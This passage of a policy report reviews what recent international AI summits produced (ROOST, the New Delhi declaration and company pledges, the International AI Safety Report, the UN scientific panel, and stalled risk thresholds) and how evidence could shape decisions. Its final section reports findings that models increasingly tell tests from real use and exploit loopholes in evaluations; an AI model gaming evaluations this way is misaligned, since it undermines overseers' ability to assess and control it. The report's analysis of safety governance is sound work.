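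All of this comes from ROOST itself, and most of it measures use or cost. Nobody has yet shown how many more cases of abuse platforms catch because ROOST exists. In November 2026 ROOST launched independent research, led by Rebecca Portnoff, into how accurately existing tools detect child abuse material. This won't measure ROOST's effect either, but it should help platforms choose which detectors to connect to Coop. Coop and Osprey also still work separately, so a reviewer's decision in Coop doesn't yet improve the rules in Osprey.

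How much credit the Paris summit deserves for ROOST is debatable. Companies paid for it and ran it, and governments had nothing to negotiate. The founders could have launched it elsewhere, although a summit with heads of government gets more attention than a press release. ROOST helps platforms deal with abuse by their users, some of it now made with AI. This work has little to do with the catastrophic risks of frontier models that brought governments to Bletchley Park.

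### The coalition and the observatories

According to techUK, the members of the Coalition for Environmentally Sustainable AI want sustainable AI to get the same weight in global discussions as AI security and ethics, and plan to "foster dialogue" and start joint projects. These aims are so open-ended that nobody could say whether the coalition had achieved them. France, the UN Environment Programme and the International Telecommunication Union lead the coalition, and one of them could still set it a target, such as getting a certain number of member companies to publish their electricity use in a common format.

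The two observatories in the Paris statement began from very different positions. The International Energy Agency already had analysts, electricity data and a study of AI's energy use under way, and it opened its observatory in April 2025, two months after the summit. The network of observatories on jobs has no named lead, so no particular official would have to answer for its failure.

### Where each output stands

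In this table, a deadline is one that the founders announced at the launch.

| Output | Owner | Deadline | Result to measure | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Safety Institute, 2023 | UK government | none | models tested before release | active as the AI Security Institute; coordinates the network |
| US AI Safety Institute, 2023 | NIST | none | models tested before release | renamed in June 2025; US still in the network in July 2026 |
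| Network of institutes, 2024 | ten members | none | joint tests and guidance | renamed in December 2025; first guidance in July 2026 |
| Current AI, 2025 | non-profit foundation | early 2030 | $2.5 billion raised | over $400 million committed; spending had just begun in July 2026 |
| ROOST, 2025 | non-profit | none | tools released and in use | both main tools released; new research begun in November 2026 |
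| Sustainable AI coalition, 2025 | France and two UN agencies | none | none stated | launched with 91 members; no target to judge it by |
| Energy observatory, 2025 | International Energy Agency | none | data published | opened in April 2025 |
| Network of job observatories, 2025 | no named lead | none | none stated | announced in February 2025 |

### What the working bodies have in common

Every body in the table with a clear record of work has staff assigned to do it. The network is only a partial exception, because it relies on the institutes' employees and the UK has been responsible for coordinating them since December 2025. A host ministry seems less important, since ROOST has none and has released more software than any other output on the list.

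Money matters too, but it doesn't explain the order in which things happened. If it did, Current AI would have been first. The projects that started quickly had something to work with before the summit: a taskforce in London, spare software at Discord, energy data at the International Energy Agency. Current AI had to build an organisation and decide what to make before it could sensibly spend anything, which is a fair excuse for a slow first year but a weaker one by the third.

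Eight cases are too few to separate these explanations, because the same bodies tend to have the money, the staff and the head start. Funders also back projects they already believe in, so a budget may be as much a sign of commitment to a project as a cause of its success. Organisations with staff also publish blog posts, while a coalition of volunteers might do useful work for years and leave little record, which would make paid bodies look better than they are.

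The head start also makes it harder to credit the summits. The outputs that worked fastest were the ones that least needed a summit. Similarly, governments at the nuclear summits got credit for uranium they had already shipped. The network of institutes is the strongest evidence that the summits themselves had influence, because it needed several governments to agree and leaders first endorsed the idea in Seoul. However, its members have had to rename it to carry on.

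## What did the New Delhi summit of 2026 produce?

The New Delhi summit produced a declaration with more endorsers than any earlier summit's, two voluntary pledges by AI companies, about ten charters, guides and platforms, and more than $200 billion in investment announcements. The declaration was the first since Bletchley Park that the United States, China and the UK all endorsed. But governments made almost no promises in it that anyone could check. The week's clearest targets, which had amounts and dates, were for building data centres and buying chips in India.

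### Why India put use first

The India AI Impact Summit opened on 16 February 2026, a year after Paris, and was the first in the series held in a developing country. India organised it around three themes, or "sutras" (people, planet and progress), and seven working groups, or "chakras", on skills, social inclusion, trusted AI, energy efficiency, science, access to AI resources, and economic growth and social good. Other governments helped run the working groups. For example, the Netherlands and Indonesia co-chaired the one on economic growth and social good, according to the OECD's *Revisit the OECD.AI Observatory's activities at the India AI Impact Summit 2026*.

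*For People, Planet, and Progress* (Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2026), a collection of essays from the think tank Carnegie India, puts attendance at about 600,000, including 22 heads of state or government. *Notes from Asia-Pacific region* (Nadkarni, 2026) gives 500,000 visitors and more than 500 sessions. Bletchley Park had about 150 people in the room, but the figures are not very comparable, since most of the visitors in New Delhi came to a technology fair and had no part in the diplomacy. Nadkarni also mentions a Guinness record set by 250,946 students who pledged to use AI responsibly.

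India justified the new agenda by arguing that most countries will never build a frontier model. Their governments need to know which AI tools work in an overstretched hospital or a school with few teachers, in languages other than English, and how to get the computing power to run them. According to Singh and colleagues, India focused on how to get existing models to people whom technology had served badly, whereas earlier hosts had focused on how to develop the most capable models safely.

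India also had its own interests in the summit. It generates nearly 20 percent of the world's data but has only about 3 percent of global data-centre capacity, so a week with the heads of the big AI companies was a chance to attract investment. CPPR's *India AI Summit*, a commentary from an Indian think tank, adds a diplomatic motive: if India did not help shape the rules for AI, American companies or European regulators would. The commentary places India between the EU's binding law and Washington's rejection of global governance, but closer to Washington.

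### Who endorsed the declaration

The declaration had 88 endorsers when India released it on 21 February. Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala had joined by the 24th, as IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) reported. The list that India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) published with the official text has 92 names: 90 countries, the EU, and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency. (One of the Carnegie India essays gives 92 countries plus the two organisations, which counts the organisations twice.)

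Of the six Bletchley countries missing from the Paris list, the United States, the UK, Israel, the Philippines and Saudi Arabia endorsed the New Delhi text, and Türkiye did not. Russia, which was not on the Bletchley list, also endorsed it. The endorsers include both Iran and Israel, and both Russia and Ukraine.

The list is less impressive for Africa. Twelve African countries endorsed the declaration. Nigeria and South Africa, two of the continent's largest economies, did not, although both had endorsed the Paris statement. The African Union Commission is also absent from the list.

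### What the declaration commits them to

The declaration's verbs are among the weakest in diplomacy. The endorsers "take note of" something six times and "recognize" something six times. They write "we will" once, to promise to "work to foster shared understanding" of how AI could serve humanity, "while respecting national sovereignty". The word "voluntary" appears ten times in about two pages.

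The word "safety" does not appear in the New Delhi text. Singh and colleagues counted 15 references to AI safety in the Bletchley Declaration, 14 in Seoul and 6 in Paris. Word counts are a crude measure, but the text also omits risk, harm, frontier AI, weapons, loss of control and the testing of models before release. In a short passage headed "Secure and Trusted AI", the endorsers recognise the importance of security in AI systems, industry's voluntary measures, technical solutions and policies that enable innovation. They do not mention the International AI Safety Report, the companies' commitments from Seoul, or any earlier AI summit.

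None of the main clauses meets the test of having an owner, a date, a measure and a checker, so a government could endorse the whole text and do nothing without breaking its word. On access, the endorsers "recognize the importance of enhancing the affordability of and access to AI resources" but do not agree to enhance either. On energy, they "underscore the importance" of efficient AI systems but give no figure for efficiency. Only the promise to foster shared understanding has an owner, and it has no date, measure or checker.

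Negotiators had settled this wording before the summit opened. The Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), a draft that officials sent to EU member states on 10 February, matches the final text almost word for word, apart from grammar corrections and a list of countries that is blank in the draft. The delay in releasing the declaration therefore did not change its content. It came out on a Saturday evening, a day later than expected, probably because India was still collecting names for the list.

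The UK's endorsement is hard to reconcile with its complaints in Paris about global governance and national security. The New Delhi text has nothing on global governance and never mentions national security. The British government may have found it easier to sign a text that avoided these subjects than one that handled them badly. But the United States also signed this time, which makes it more plausible that Washington's position had influenced the UK's decision in Paris.

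### The company pledges

On 19 February India's IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, announced the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, which thirteen companies signed. Telecom Live's *‘New Delhi Frontier AI’ pact pushes inclusive global artificial intelligence* names Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta, and the Indian developers Sarvam, BharatGen, Gnani and Soket AI. Singh and colleagues also name Amazon.

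The first pledge is to publish anonymised, aggregated data on how people use the companies' AI systems, so that governments can see how AI affects jobs, skills and productivity. Kulkarni (2026) writes in *From Dialogue to Deployment*, an article in a pro-government Indian weekly, that the companies are to publish the data by the next summit. If so, the pledge has the same kind of useful deadline as the Seoul one.

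The measure is weaker than the deadline, since a company could probably keep this promise with one chart in a blog post. The thirteen companies also don't have to use the same categories. If one counts conversations about accounting and another counts customers who are accountants, a labour ministry can't add the figures together to find out how many accountants use AI at work. Anthropic and OpenAI had already published research on how people use their chatbots before the summit, so the pledge may require nothing new from them.

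The second pledge is to test AI systems better in under-represented languages and cultures. Singapore's joint exercise in ten languages had shown that the problem is real. But the pledge names no languages, sets no date, and leaves companies "flexibility" in their choice of tools and methods, according to Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* (2026). A company could keep it by testing its model in one extra language. To make the pledge checkable, the companies could have named twenty languages and promised results on a common test before the Geneva summit. The Singapore exercise suggests this was feasible.

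Neither pledge covers the severe risks that similar companies had addressed in Seoul. *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026) quotes two reactions. The computer scientist Stuart Russell thought it a good sign "that there were any commitments at all" and hoped that binding agreements would follow. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute said that people in the corridors had discussed child safety, national security and loss of control more urgently than ever, but that none of this appeared in the official outcome.

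### The charters, guides and platforms

IndiaAI's *Key Outcomes*, a page from the Indian government's AI programme, lists twelve documents. Two are the declaration and the company pledges. Most of the others come from the working groups, and smaller sets of governments endorsed some of them separately:

- The guiding principles on skills and retraining have 24 endorsers.
- The Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI, on access to computing power, data and models, has 22 according to Kulkarni and CPPR, and 25 according to Singh and colleagues. Some may have joined late, as with the declaration.
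- The guiding principles on efficient AI and the guidance note on AI governance have 22 each.
- The Alliance for Advancing Inclusion Through AI has 20 countries and UNICEF.

All of these texts are voluntary, yet each has only about a quarter as many endorsers as the declaration. This is partly because India let countries pick the subjects they cared about. But the gap also suggests that many governments were willing to take note of a charter they did not want to endorse.

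The smaller groups in New Delhi mostly added more principles. Their contributions resembled the house gifts of the Nuclear Security Summits in form but were less concrete. Ukraine's house gift, for example, was a pledge to give up uranium by a set date.

#### The Trusted AI Commons

The most practical of these outputs is the Trusted AI Commons, an online collection of tools for testing AI systems. It is meant to include benchmarks, methods for auditing a system or reducing its bias, and frameworks for red-teaming (deliberately attacking a model to find its weaknesses). The working group reasoned that countries broadly agree on the principles of responsible AI but many lack the means to apply them. CPPR gives the example of a government in Nigeria or Tanzania that wants to know whether an AI system it is buying treats people fairly. Shared tests would let that government check without first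 building a testing institute.

By February 2026, UNICEF and 22 countries, including the UK, France, Japan, Brazil and Nigeria, had endorsed the Trusted AI Commons, but the United States had not. India hosts a small secretariat, and a steering group is to meet twice a year. Most of the summit's other outputs lack both a responsible body and a regular meeting schedule. The group should have met at least once by December 2026, and published minutes would be an easy first sign that it is active. Singh and colleagues describe the working group's proposal as an "AI Safety Commons", so some of the safety work did continue in New Delhi, under another name and outside the declaration.

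#### The Global AI Impact Commons

The Global AI Impact Commons is a catalogue of AI projects that have already helped particular groups, such as farmers, students or patients. Each entry lists, in a standard format, the project's results, its partners, and the money, staff and technology it needed. One entry covers Adalat AI, a tool for courtrooms in India. The tool needs few resources and suits countries with a similar common law tradition, and pilots have begun in Africa.

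Carnegie India helped build the catalogue, so its scholars are not neutral, but they are frank about its weaknesses. They say that someone has to verify new entries and update old ones, and that the catalogue needs a permanent institution and steady funding. They also want it to include failed projects. This seems essential for governments that want to copy a project from elsewhere, because a health ministry that reads only about successes can't tell whether a project like the one it is considering usually works or worked only once.

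### The money and the chips

Vaishnaw said India expected more than $200 billion of investment in AI and related technology over the next two years. CPPR and Construction World's *IndiaAI Mission Expands AI Tools Courses and Compute Capacity* give a figure of about $250 billion. The two biggest pledges came from Indian conglomerates. Reliance pledged $110 billion over seven years, and Adani pledged $100 billion by 2035 for data centres running on renewable power.

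The Reliance and Adani pledges alone add up to $210 billion, but they run for longer than two years. If both companies spent evenly, they would spend only about $50 billion by early 2028. The minister may have expected some $150 billion from everyone else, but it seems more likely that the headline figure combines plans with very different end dates. Some of the money was also not new, since Microsoft's announcement built on $17.5 billion it had committed to India the year before.

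The Indian government set a clearer target of 100,000 GPUs, the chips that train and run AI models, by the end of 2026. It had more than 38,000 available around the time of the summit and was adding 20,000, which would leave it about 42,000 short. If the government publishes a count in January 2027, anyone will be able to check whether it met the target.

The data centres will also test whether India acts on the principles on efficient AI that it endorsed, which call for ways to measure energy and water use. Singh and colleagues report that India's data-centre capacity could grow from 1.5 gigawatts in 2025 to 9 by 2030, and that most existing centres are in the country's most water-stressed cities. India has no national policy on building and running data centres, and developers can build one without a comprehensive environmental assessment. The principles would have a practical effect if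 they led the government to require Reliance and Adani to publish their water use.

### What has happened since February

The table brings together the main outputs. None of them has a named outside checker.

| Output | Owner | Date | Measure | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declaration | 92 endorsers jointly | none | none | four endorsers added since its release |
| Pledge on usage data | 13 companies | next summit | data published, in no set form | not yet due |
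| Pledge on languages | 13 companies | none | none | no target to judge it by |
| Trusted AI Commons | secretariat in India | none | none | framework published |
| Global AI Impact Commons | no permanent institution | none | none | had documented cases by April 2026 |
| 100,000 GPUs | Indian government | end of 2026 | number of GPUs | over 38,000 available, 20,000 being added |
| Reliance investment | Reliance | seven years | $110 billion | announced |
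| Adani investment | Adani | 2035 | $100 billion | announced |

India has delivered mostly documents so far. In late March, two officials discussed the outcomes on a government YouTube programme, and the summary in NeGD's *‘Ask Our Experts’ Showcases Key Outcomes of India AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026) lists the launches again but gives no figures on use. It also mentions the Resilient AI Challenge, a competition for AI that needs few resources, which India is running with France and UNESCO.

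At the summit, the OECD released guidance for companies on managing the risks of AI. It planned to follow this with an online tool in mid-2026, according to AusNCP's *OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* (2026), a page from the Australian office that promotes OECD standards for business. This plan was easier to check than most of those above, but the OECD would surely have published its guidance without the summit.

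### Was the wide agreement worth it?

The case for the summit rests on who took part. Singh and colleagues argue that India proved a developing country can set the terms of a major negotiation on technology and get the big powers to accept them. Kulkarni says that shifting the focus from harms to benefits allowed governments that disagree about regulation to reach agreement, and calls the texts necessary precursors to binding agreements. Participants in the Global Network Initiative's workshop that May, who had no stake in India's prestige, found that organisations from Africa, Asia and Latin America had taken part in a way they had not at earlier summits.

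Nolan found the week "thinner on binding commitments" than on investment, and some policymakers told her that it often felt more like a trade fair than a diplomatic gathering. CPPR points out that company bosses and heads of state had a roundtable and a plenary, while civil society and labour leaders had no equivalent platform. The White House's Michael Kratsios used his speech in New Delhi to reject global governance of AI, and his government then endorsed the declaration. The two positions were consistent because the declaration contains no provisions for global governance.

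The clause on access shows the problem best. According to Nolan, the United States and China control roughly 90 percent of the world's AI computing infrastructure. Both endorsed a declaration about sharing AI resources more widely, but it does not require either country to share its chips.

Both sides have a point, but they are judging different things. The summit did widen participation, and would have done so even without a declaration. The number of endorsers is much weaker evidence of success, because signing required nothing of governments, and support fell by about three quarters when they had to endorse the charters and principles one by one. Nobody can know how many would have endorsed a stronger declaration, since the draft of 10 February was already weak.

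Evidence over the next year could change that judgement. If the thirteen companies publish comparable data before Geneva, including figures they were not already releasing, the summit will have produced data that labour ministries can use. Records of governments testing systems with the Trusted AI Commons, or of courts and hospitals copying projects from the catalogue, would show that developing countries gained more from the summit than the chance to attend.

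The best test of the declaration will be the text that the next summit, in Geneva, produces. The Swiss ambassador Thomas Schneider said in New Delhi that Geneva would build on the outcomes of all four earlier summits (Schneider 2026, *From New Delhi to Geneva*). A vague text can lead to an exact one, as the ozone agreements showed. If most of the 90 countries accept even one dated, measurable promise in Geneva, then Kulkarni was right about precursors. If the United States or China drops out as soon as the wording gets stricter, then the agreement in New Delhi was possible only because it required nothing of the countries that joined.

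## How can technical evidence lead to specific summit decisions?

Someone has to tell governments what to measure before they can make a dated, measurable promise about AI risk. The AI summits have had good scientific assessments since 2024, but no reliable way to turn them into decisions. Scientists twice published a major report about a week before officials had a near-final declaration, and nobody had the job of turning the science into options for ministers.

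### From a finding to a duty

Joint tests by the AI safety institutes found that chatbots' safeguards are stronger in some languages than in others. The table shows what would have to happen before a summit could take specific action on this.

| Step | Who acts | What they would produce |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific finding | researchers, institutes | tests showing that safeguards vary by language |
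| Agreed assessment | an expert panel | a judgement on how big the gap is and how sure anyone can be |
| Technical guidance | institutes, standards bodies | one test, with the same prompts and scoring everywhere |
| Negotiated text | governments, companies | a promise to test new models in twenty listed languages |
| Assigned duty | a named institute | results, due two months before the next summit |
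| Reporting | the institute, then ministers | published scores, and an answer from each developer that did badly |

The companies' language pledge in New Delhi went almost straight from the finding to the text, without a common test to refer to.

The process can fail at any step. A company may withhold a finding, or a new host may lose interest before anyone reports. Judging by the summits' record, though, it fails mostly in the middle of the table, between the assessment and the duty.

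### The International AI Safety Report

The International AI Safety Report is the summits' main scientific assessment. Countries at the Bletchley Park summit gave it a shared political mandate, but Britain largely runs it. Its secretariat is in the UK's AI Security Institute, according to IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*. Staff at Mila, Yoshua Bengio's research institute in Montreal, share the work.

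There have been three editions and two shorter updates:

- **May 2024:** an interim edition, just before Seoul
- **29 January 2025:** the first full edition, before Paris
- **October 2025:** a Key Update on advances in reasoning models and the difficulty of monitoring them
- **November 2025:** a second Key Update, on technical safeguards and risk management
- **3 February 2026:** the second full edition, before New Delhi

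The dates for the full editions come from an encyclopedia article, *International AI Safety Report*. AAP's *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released* says the updates were meant to keep decision-makers informed between editions.

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote the second edition with a team of more than 30, and over 100 experts contributed. They narrowed its scope to risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities and dropped subjects such as copyright and bias. Civil society groups and companies including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic reviewed drafts. The writers had full discretion over the content, with Bengio ultimately responsible.

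Governments take part by nominating members of an Expert Advisory Panel, which gives "technical feedback only" and does not approve the text. The panel's published list for the second edition has 29 countries, plus the EU, the OECD and the UN. It includes Mexico, New Zealand and every country on the original Bletchley list, including China, except the United States. Because US companies build most of the leading models, the country's absence must make it harder to use the report as common ground.

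The report does not recommend policies, so governments that disagree about regulation can all nominate experts, and nobody can easily dismiss the findings as lobbying. But ministers can also praise the report without acting on it. In his foreword to the second edition, India's IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, listed model evaluations, dangerous capability thresholds and "if-then" safety commitments among its practical approaches. Less than three weeks later, his government released the New Delhi declaration, which contains none of them.

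The timing made it harder for the report to influence the summit texts. The first full edition came out eight days before EU member states approved the Paris statement, and the second came out seven days before officials circulated the nearly final New Delhi text. Governments' nominees had seen drafts earlier, so governments had some knowledge of the contents, but a week gives diplomats too little time to rewrite a declaration in response to a new report of that length.

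It's also uncertain who will pay for the next edition and who will formally receive it. In Seoul, ministers resolved to "advance future evidence-based reports on AI risk" but didn't name a funder. The UK is the obvious candidate because it commissioned the earlier editions, and the Geneva summit is the obvious audience, but nothing governments have signed at the summits guarantees either.

### The UN's scientific panel

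Since 2025 there has been a second global assessment, by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the UN General Assembly created. Its 40 members serve in a personal capacity, and Bengio co-chairs it with the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa. The United States and China have two members each, and the other countries represented include Burkina Faso, Cabo Verde, and Saint Kitts and Nevis.

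The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) covers much more ground than the International AI Safety Report, with findings in seven areas that include education, agriculture, human rights, children's safety and security. The panel's members had full control over the content and describe it as a broad consensus, though no member has to agree with every point. Like Bengio's other team, which wrote the International AI Safety Report, they aim to be relevant to policy without prescribing it.

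On frontier AI, the two groups largely agree. Both describe an "evidence dilemma", in which governments may choose the wrong measures if they act early, or act too late if they wait. The UN panel also found that most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess the most capable models, and that the institutions needed for independent assessment are still "embryonic". The groups overlap, so their agreement is less independent than it looks. Besides Bengio, at least two members of the UN panel, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, were senior advisers on the 2026 safety report.

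The UN panel has a regular audience in the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The United Nations (2026) released the panel's preliminary report on 1 July, five days before governments met for the first Dialogue, and expects a comprehensive report in 2027. According to beSpacific's *UN*, the comprehensive report is to inform the second Dialogue in New York in May 2027. If it arrives on time, the Swiss will have it at least three weeks before the Geneva summit, which is enough time to use it in speeches but not to negotiate a text.

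A second report probably isn't wasteful. A health ministry in a country with no AI developers has little use for a long analysis of frontier risks, and a safety institute needs more detail on those risks than a report on seven areas can give. But neither panel drafts decisions, so having two doesn't close the gap between evidence and decisions.

### What happened to the thresholds promised in Seoul

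The ministers' plan for risk thresholds best shows where the process fails. Ministers had a subject, a deadline and plenty of interested experts, but produced no thresholds.

The AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024) set out a plan to identify thresholds and to define the capabilities that could pose severe risks. It described having proposals ready before the Paris summit only as an "ambition".

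Ministers already had the interim safety report and detailed safety frameworks published by three companies. They could name the capabilities that worried them most, but they lacked a good way to measure these capabilities and acknowledged that they needed more data on some of the risks.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 22 May 2024 | Ministers in Seoul plan to develop threshold proposals |
| July to October 2024 | The OECD runs a public consultation and a survey of experts |
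| November 2024 | Researchers present early results to an OECD expert group |
| 29 January 2025 | The first full International AI Safety Report comes out |
| 6 February 2025 | EU member states approve the Paris statement |
| 7 February 2025 | Experts discuss thresholds at an official side event |
| 10 February 2025 | The Paris summit opens |
| August 2025 | The full survey results come out |

The experts met to discuss thresholds the morning after the EU approved a statement that didn't mention them. According to the programme in OECD's *Thresholds for Frontier AI*, the two-hour session took place at an engineering school in Palaiseau, outside Paris, with speakers from Google DeepMind, Meta, the EU's AI Office and the nuclear and aviation fields. The chair of the summit's safety working group helped open it, so the organisers must have known about the subject.

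The summary in OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* ends with questions about how to measure each type of threshold, how to build consensus, and what to do when a model crosses one. It includes an email address for people working on the answers.

Transformer's *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit* said that the summit was supposed to build on the Seoul promises and "ignored them entirely". This criticism is fair to the summit's statement but not to the people in Palaiseau, who had done some of the preparatory work. There were also plenty of requests for concrete thresholds. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) cites one from a month before Paris, in a consultation report by the Future Society, a non-profit.

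For *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) asked experts to rate their agreement with 98 statements on a scale from −2 to +2. Of the 379 people they invited, 166 took part.

| Statement | Average answer |
|---|---|
| Outsiders should be able to verify thresholds | +1.56 |
| Conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set | +1.54 |
| Thresholds should be enforceable | +1.46 |
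| Governments alone should set thresholds | −0.42 |
| AI companies alone should set thresholds | −1.43 |

Officials could have used this evidence in Paris to support at least a modest proposal, in which governments and companies set the thresholds together and a third party checks them. Most experts also wanted companies to disclose publicly when a model crosses a threshold. They disagreed about how else to respond, and about a third had no view on whether thresholds should be numerical.

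The science was incomplete, but ministers got no proposals at all mainly because nobody was responsible for writing one. The OECD asked useful questions in a survey but did not draft a proposal, and the next host had other priorities.

In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) found that there was still no authoritative, universally accepted set of thresholds of the kind ministers had described in Seoul.

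### What a usable threshold would contain

A usable threshold has four parts: a capability, a test for it, a result that triggers action, and the action. The companies' own thresholds mostly include the capability and the action, but little about the test or the result that would trigger the action.

Their rules on cyber-attacks show the problem. Jackson and colleagues compared how the rules describe "uplift", which means how much more someone can do with the model than without it. Amazon's refer to "material" uplift to an attacker, Microsoft's to "meaningful" uplift and Google's to "sufficient" uplift. The three adjectives might describe the same amount or very different ones. Magic, a smaller developer, gives a number. Its threshold is a model that makes it ten times cheaper for an expert attacker to find unknown software flaws or break critical infrastructure, but someone would still need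 to establish what that costs today.

The phrase "than without it" doesn't specify a baseline. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) points out that developers measure added risk from different baselines. If one company compares its model with a search engine and another compares an equally dangerous model with a rival's chatbot, the second can report little added risk because the rival's chatbot already poses similar dangers.

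Here is an invented threshold for biological weapons that has all four parts.

- **Capability:** the model helps people with no laboratory training to grow a virus.
- **Test:** two groups of novices try to grow a harmless stand-in. One group has the internet, and the other has the internet and the model.
- **Trigger:** the model raises the success rate by 15 percentage points or more.
- **Response:** the developer tells the safety institutes within a week and delays release until a repeat of the test, with safeguards on, shows a rise of less than 5 points.

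Suppose there are 100 people in each group, and 10 succeed without the model and 30 with it. The measured rise is 20 points, which is above the 15-point threshold. But with groups that small, the usual 95 percent margin of error is about 11 points either way, so the true rise could be as low as 9 points or as high as 31. To be confident that it exceeded 15, the testers would need around 500 people in each group, and an experiment that large would be very expensive to repeat for every new model.

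Someone therefore has to decide what happens when a test is inconclusive. The developer could be allowed to release the model unless the test proves it is over the line, or required to hold it back unless the test proves it is under. These rules lead to opposite decisions from the same inconclusive data. Biology can't settle which rule is right, because the choice is about how much risk the public should bear, so ministers should make it.

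Some companies have in effect already used the cautious rule. According to Bengio and colleagues, several companies added safeguards to models released in 2025 because testing "could not rule out" that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

#### Should governments measure something else?

The simplest alternative is to count the computing power used to train a model. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, favours this as a first filter because a government can apply it before training starts, whereas people often discover a model's capabilities only afterwards. He describes a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. But a more efficient developer can get the same capability with less computing power, and the experts in the OECD survey widely agreed that computing power alone shouldn't determine whether a risk is acceptable.

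The most ambitious alternative is to set a limit on the harm itself, as aviation does. The US regulator limits failures that would prevent an aircraft from flying on and landing safely to one per billion flight-hours. Nobody can calculate a comparable rate for AI yet. According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), AI thresholds are still largely qualitative or based on capabilities.

Jackson and colleagues suggest using Bayesian networks, which break a risk into linked steps, give each a probability and update it as evidence comes in. In an invented example, criminals send a million phishing emails, 3 percent of recipients click, a tenth of those lose money and the average loss is €500, for a total of €1.5 million. If AI doubles the share who click, the total doubles to €3 million. If better spam filters then stop half of the emails, it falls back to €1.5 million. A test of only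 the AI's writing would not measure the effect of the filters.

This is a promising way to combine evidence, but the result is only as reliable as its least reliable estimate. There is plenty of data on phishing but hardly any on AI systems escaping human control, so a simple capability test is probably the best option for that risk for now.

### The Singapore Consensus

Better tests need research, and the Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities is the most widely supported list of what to research. More than 100 people from 11 countries, including researchers from American and Chinese institutions and from leading AI companies, met in Singapore in April 2025. They published it in May, drawing on the first full edition of Bengio's report.

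The participants divided the work into three areas: assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, and keeping control of systems after release. Risk assessment includes better measurement of dangerous capabilities, which the Seoul ministers lacked. The participants also looked for subjects on which rivals could safely work together. Competing aircraft makers share some safety information because a crash hurts all of them, and rivals in AI should have a similar reason to share some research, such as methods for verifying that a developer has done what it promised.

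The document came three months after the Paris summit and was good evidence that scientists from rival countries could still agree on something specific. But it is easier to agree on research topics than on limits for AI. The document gives no country a task and sets aside no money, and it lists so many topics that almost any safety researcher could claim to be working on it. A summit host could make it far more useful by picking one item, such as a common test of how much AI models help people make biological weapons, and finding three governments to pay for it by a certain date.

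### What the ozone and climate panels do differently

The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 ozone treaty, is a better model for turning evidence into decisions than the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). People often call Bengio's report the AI equivalent of the IPCC.

The negotiators of the Montreal Protocol scheduled future decisions in the treaty itself. Since 1990, governments have had to review their limits on ozone-depleting chemicals at least every four years. They must convene expert panels at least a year before each review, and the panels have a year to report. Three standing panels now cover the science of the ozone layer, the effects of its loss, and the technology and economics of replacing the chemicals. The last panel is very important because it tells governments which substitutes exist and how soon industry could switch.

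Governments can then tighten the limits on chemicals already in the treaty without another round of ratification. In 1987 they agreed to halve CFCs, the main chemicals, by the end of the century. In 1990 they changed this to a complete phase-out by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the date for industrialised countries to 1996.

The IPCC concentrates on getting governments to agree about the science. Its scientists write long reports, then go through the summary line by line with government delegates until everybody accepts it. The scientists can refuse changes that contradict the underlying report. A government that has accepted the summary will find it hard to dispute the findings later.

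A government can approve scientific findings and still decline to act on them. In October 2018 governments approved the summary of a special report on 1.5 degrees of warming. Two months later, at the UN climate talks in Katowice, the United States, Russia, Saudi Arabia and Kuwait would not agree to "welcome" the report.

| Body | Governments' role in the text | Decision due afterwards |
|---|---|---|
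| International AI Safety Report | nominees comment on drafts | none |
| UN scientific panel on AI | none | none, though governments discuss the report |
| Montreal Protocol panels | set the panels' terms of reference | review of the limits, at least every four years |
| IPCC | approve the summary line by line | none by the IPCC itself; the reports inform UN climate talks |

Line-by-line approval would be a poor choice for AI because it is slow and would let every government try to weaken findings about its own companies. The Montreal calendar is much more attractive. A host could copy part of it without a treaty by asking for the evidence a year before the summit and promising that ministers will respond to it.

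The ozone comparison makes AI governance look easier than it is, though. Velasco and colleagues note that the Montreal Protocol succeeded partly because its scope was clear. A few companies made a short list of chemicals, their customers could use substitutes, and quantities of CFCs were easy to measure. The treaty was also legally binding. An AI summit with a Montreal-style timetable would have a better-prepared debate but might still not reach a decision.

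### Is the evidence good enough to act on?

Critics of this approach can say that the evidence will always be out of date. The UN panel cites a study in which the length of certain software tasks that leading AI systems can complete doubled every four to seven months. The Geneva summit opens about 16 months after the second edition of Bengio's report came out. If the doubling continued at that pace, systems on the market by then could handle tasks roughly five to sixteen times as long as the systems available to the report's writers could.

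This is a good reason not to base a decision on last year's report, and it is also the best argument for thresholds. If governments agree today on what to do when a model passes a certain test, they don't need to predict when that will happen. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol before scientists had firmly established what was causing the Antarctic ozone hole, then tightened it as the evidence came in. But thresholds work only if somebody tests each new model in time.

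A more serious problem is that a dangerous model could pass the tests. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. Developers also have a commercial reason to prefer tests that their models pass. At the side event in Palaiseau, some participants doubted that limits for AI could be as precise as those for aviation and nuclear power, since AI systems keep changing and there are few past accidents to learn from. Others replied that nuclear power was also new when people began discussing thresholds for it.

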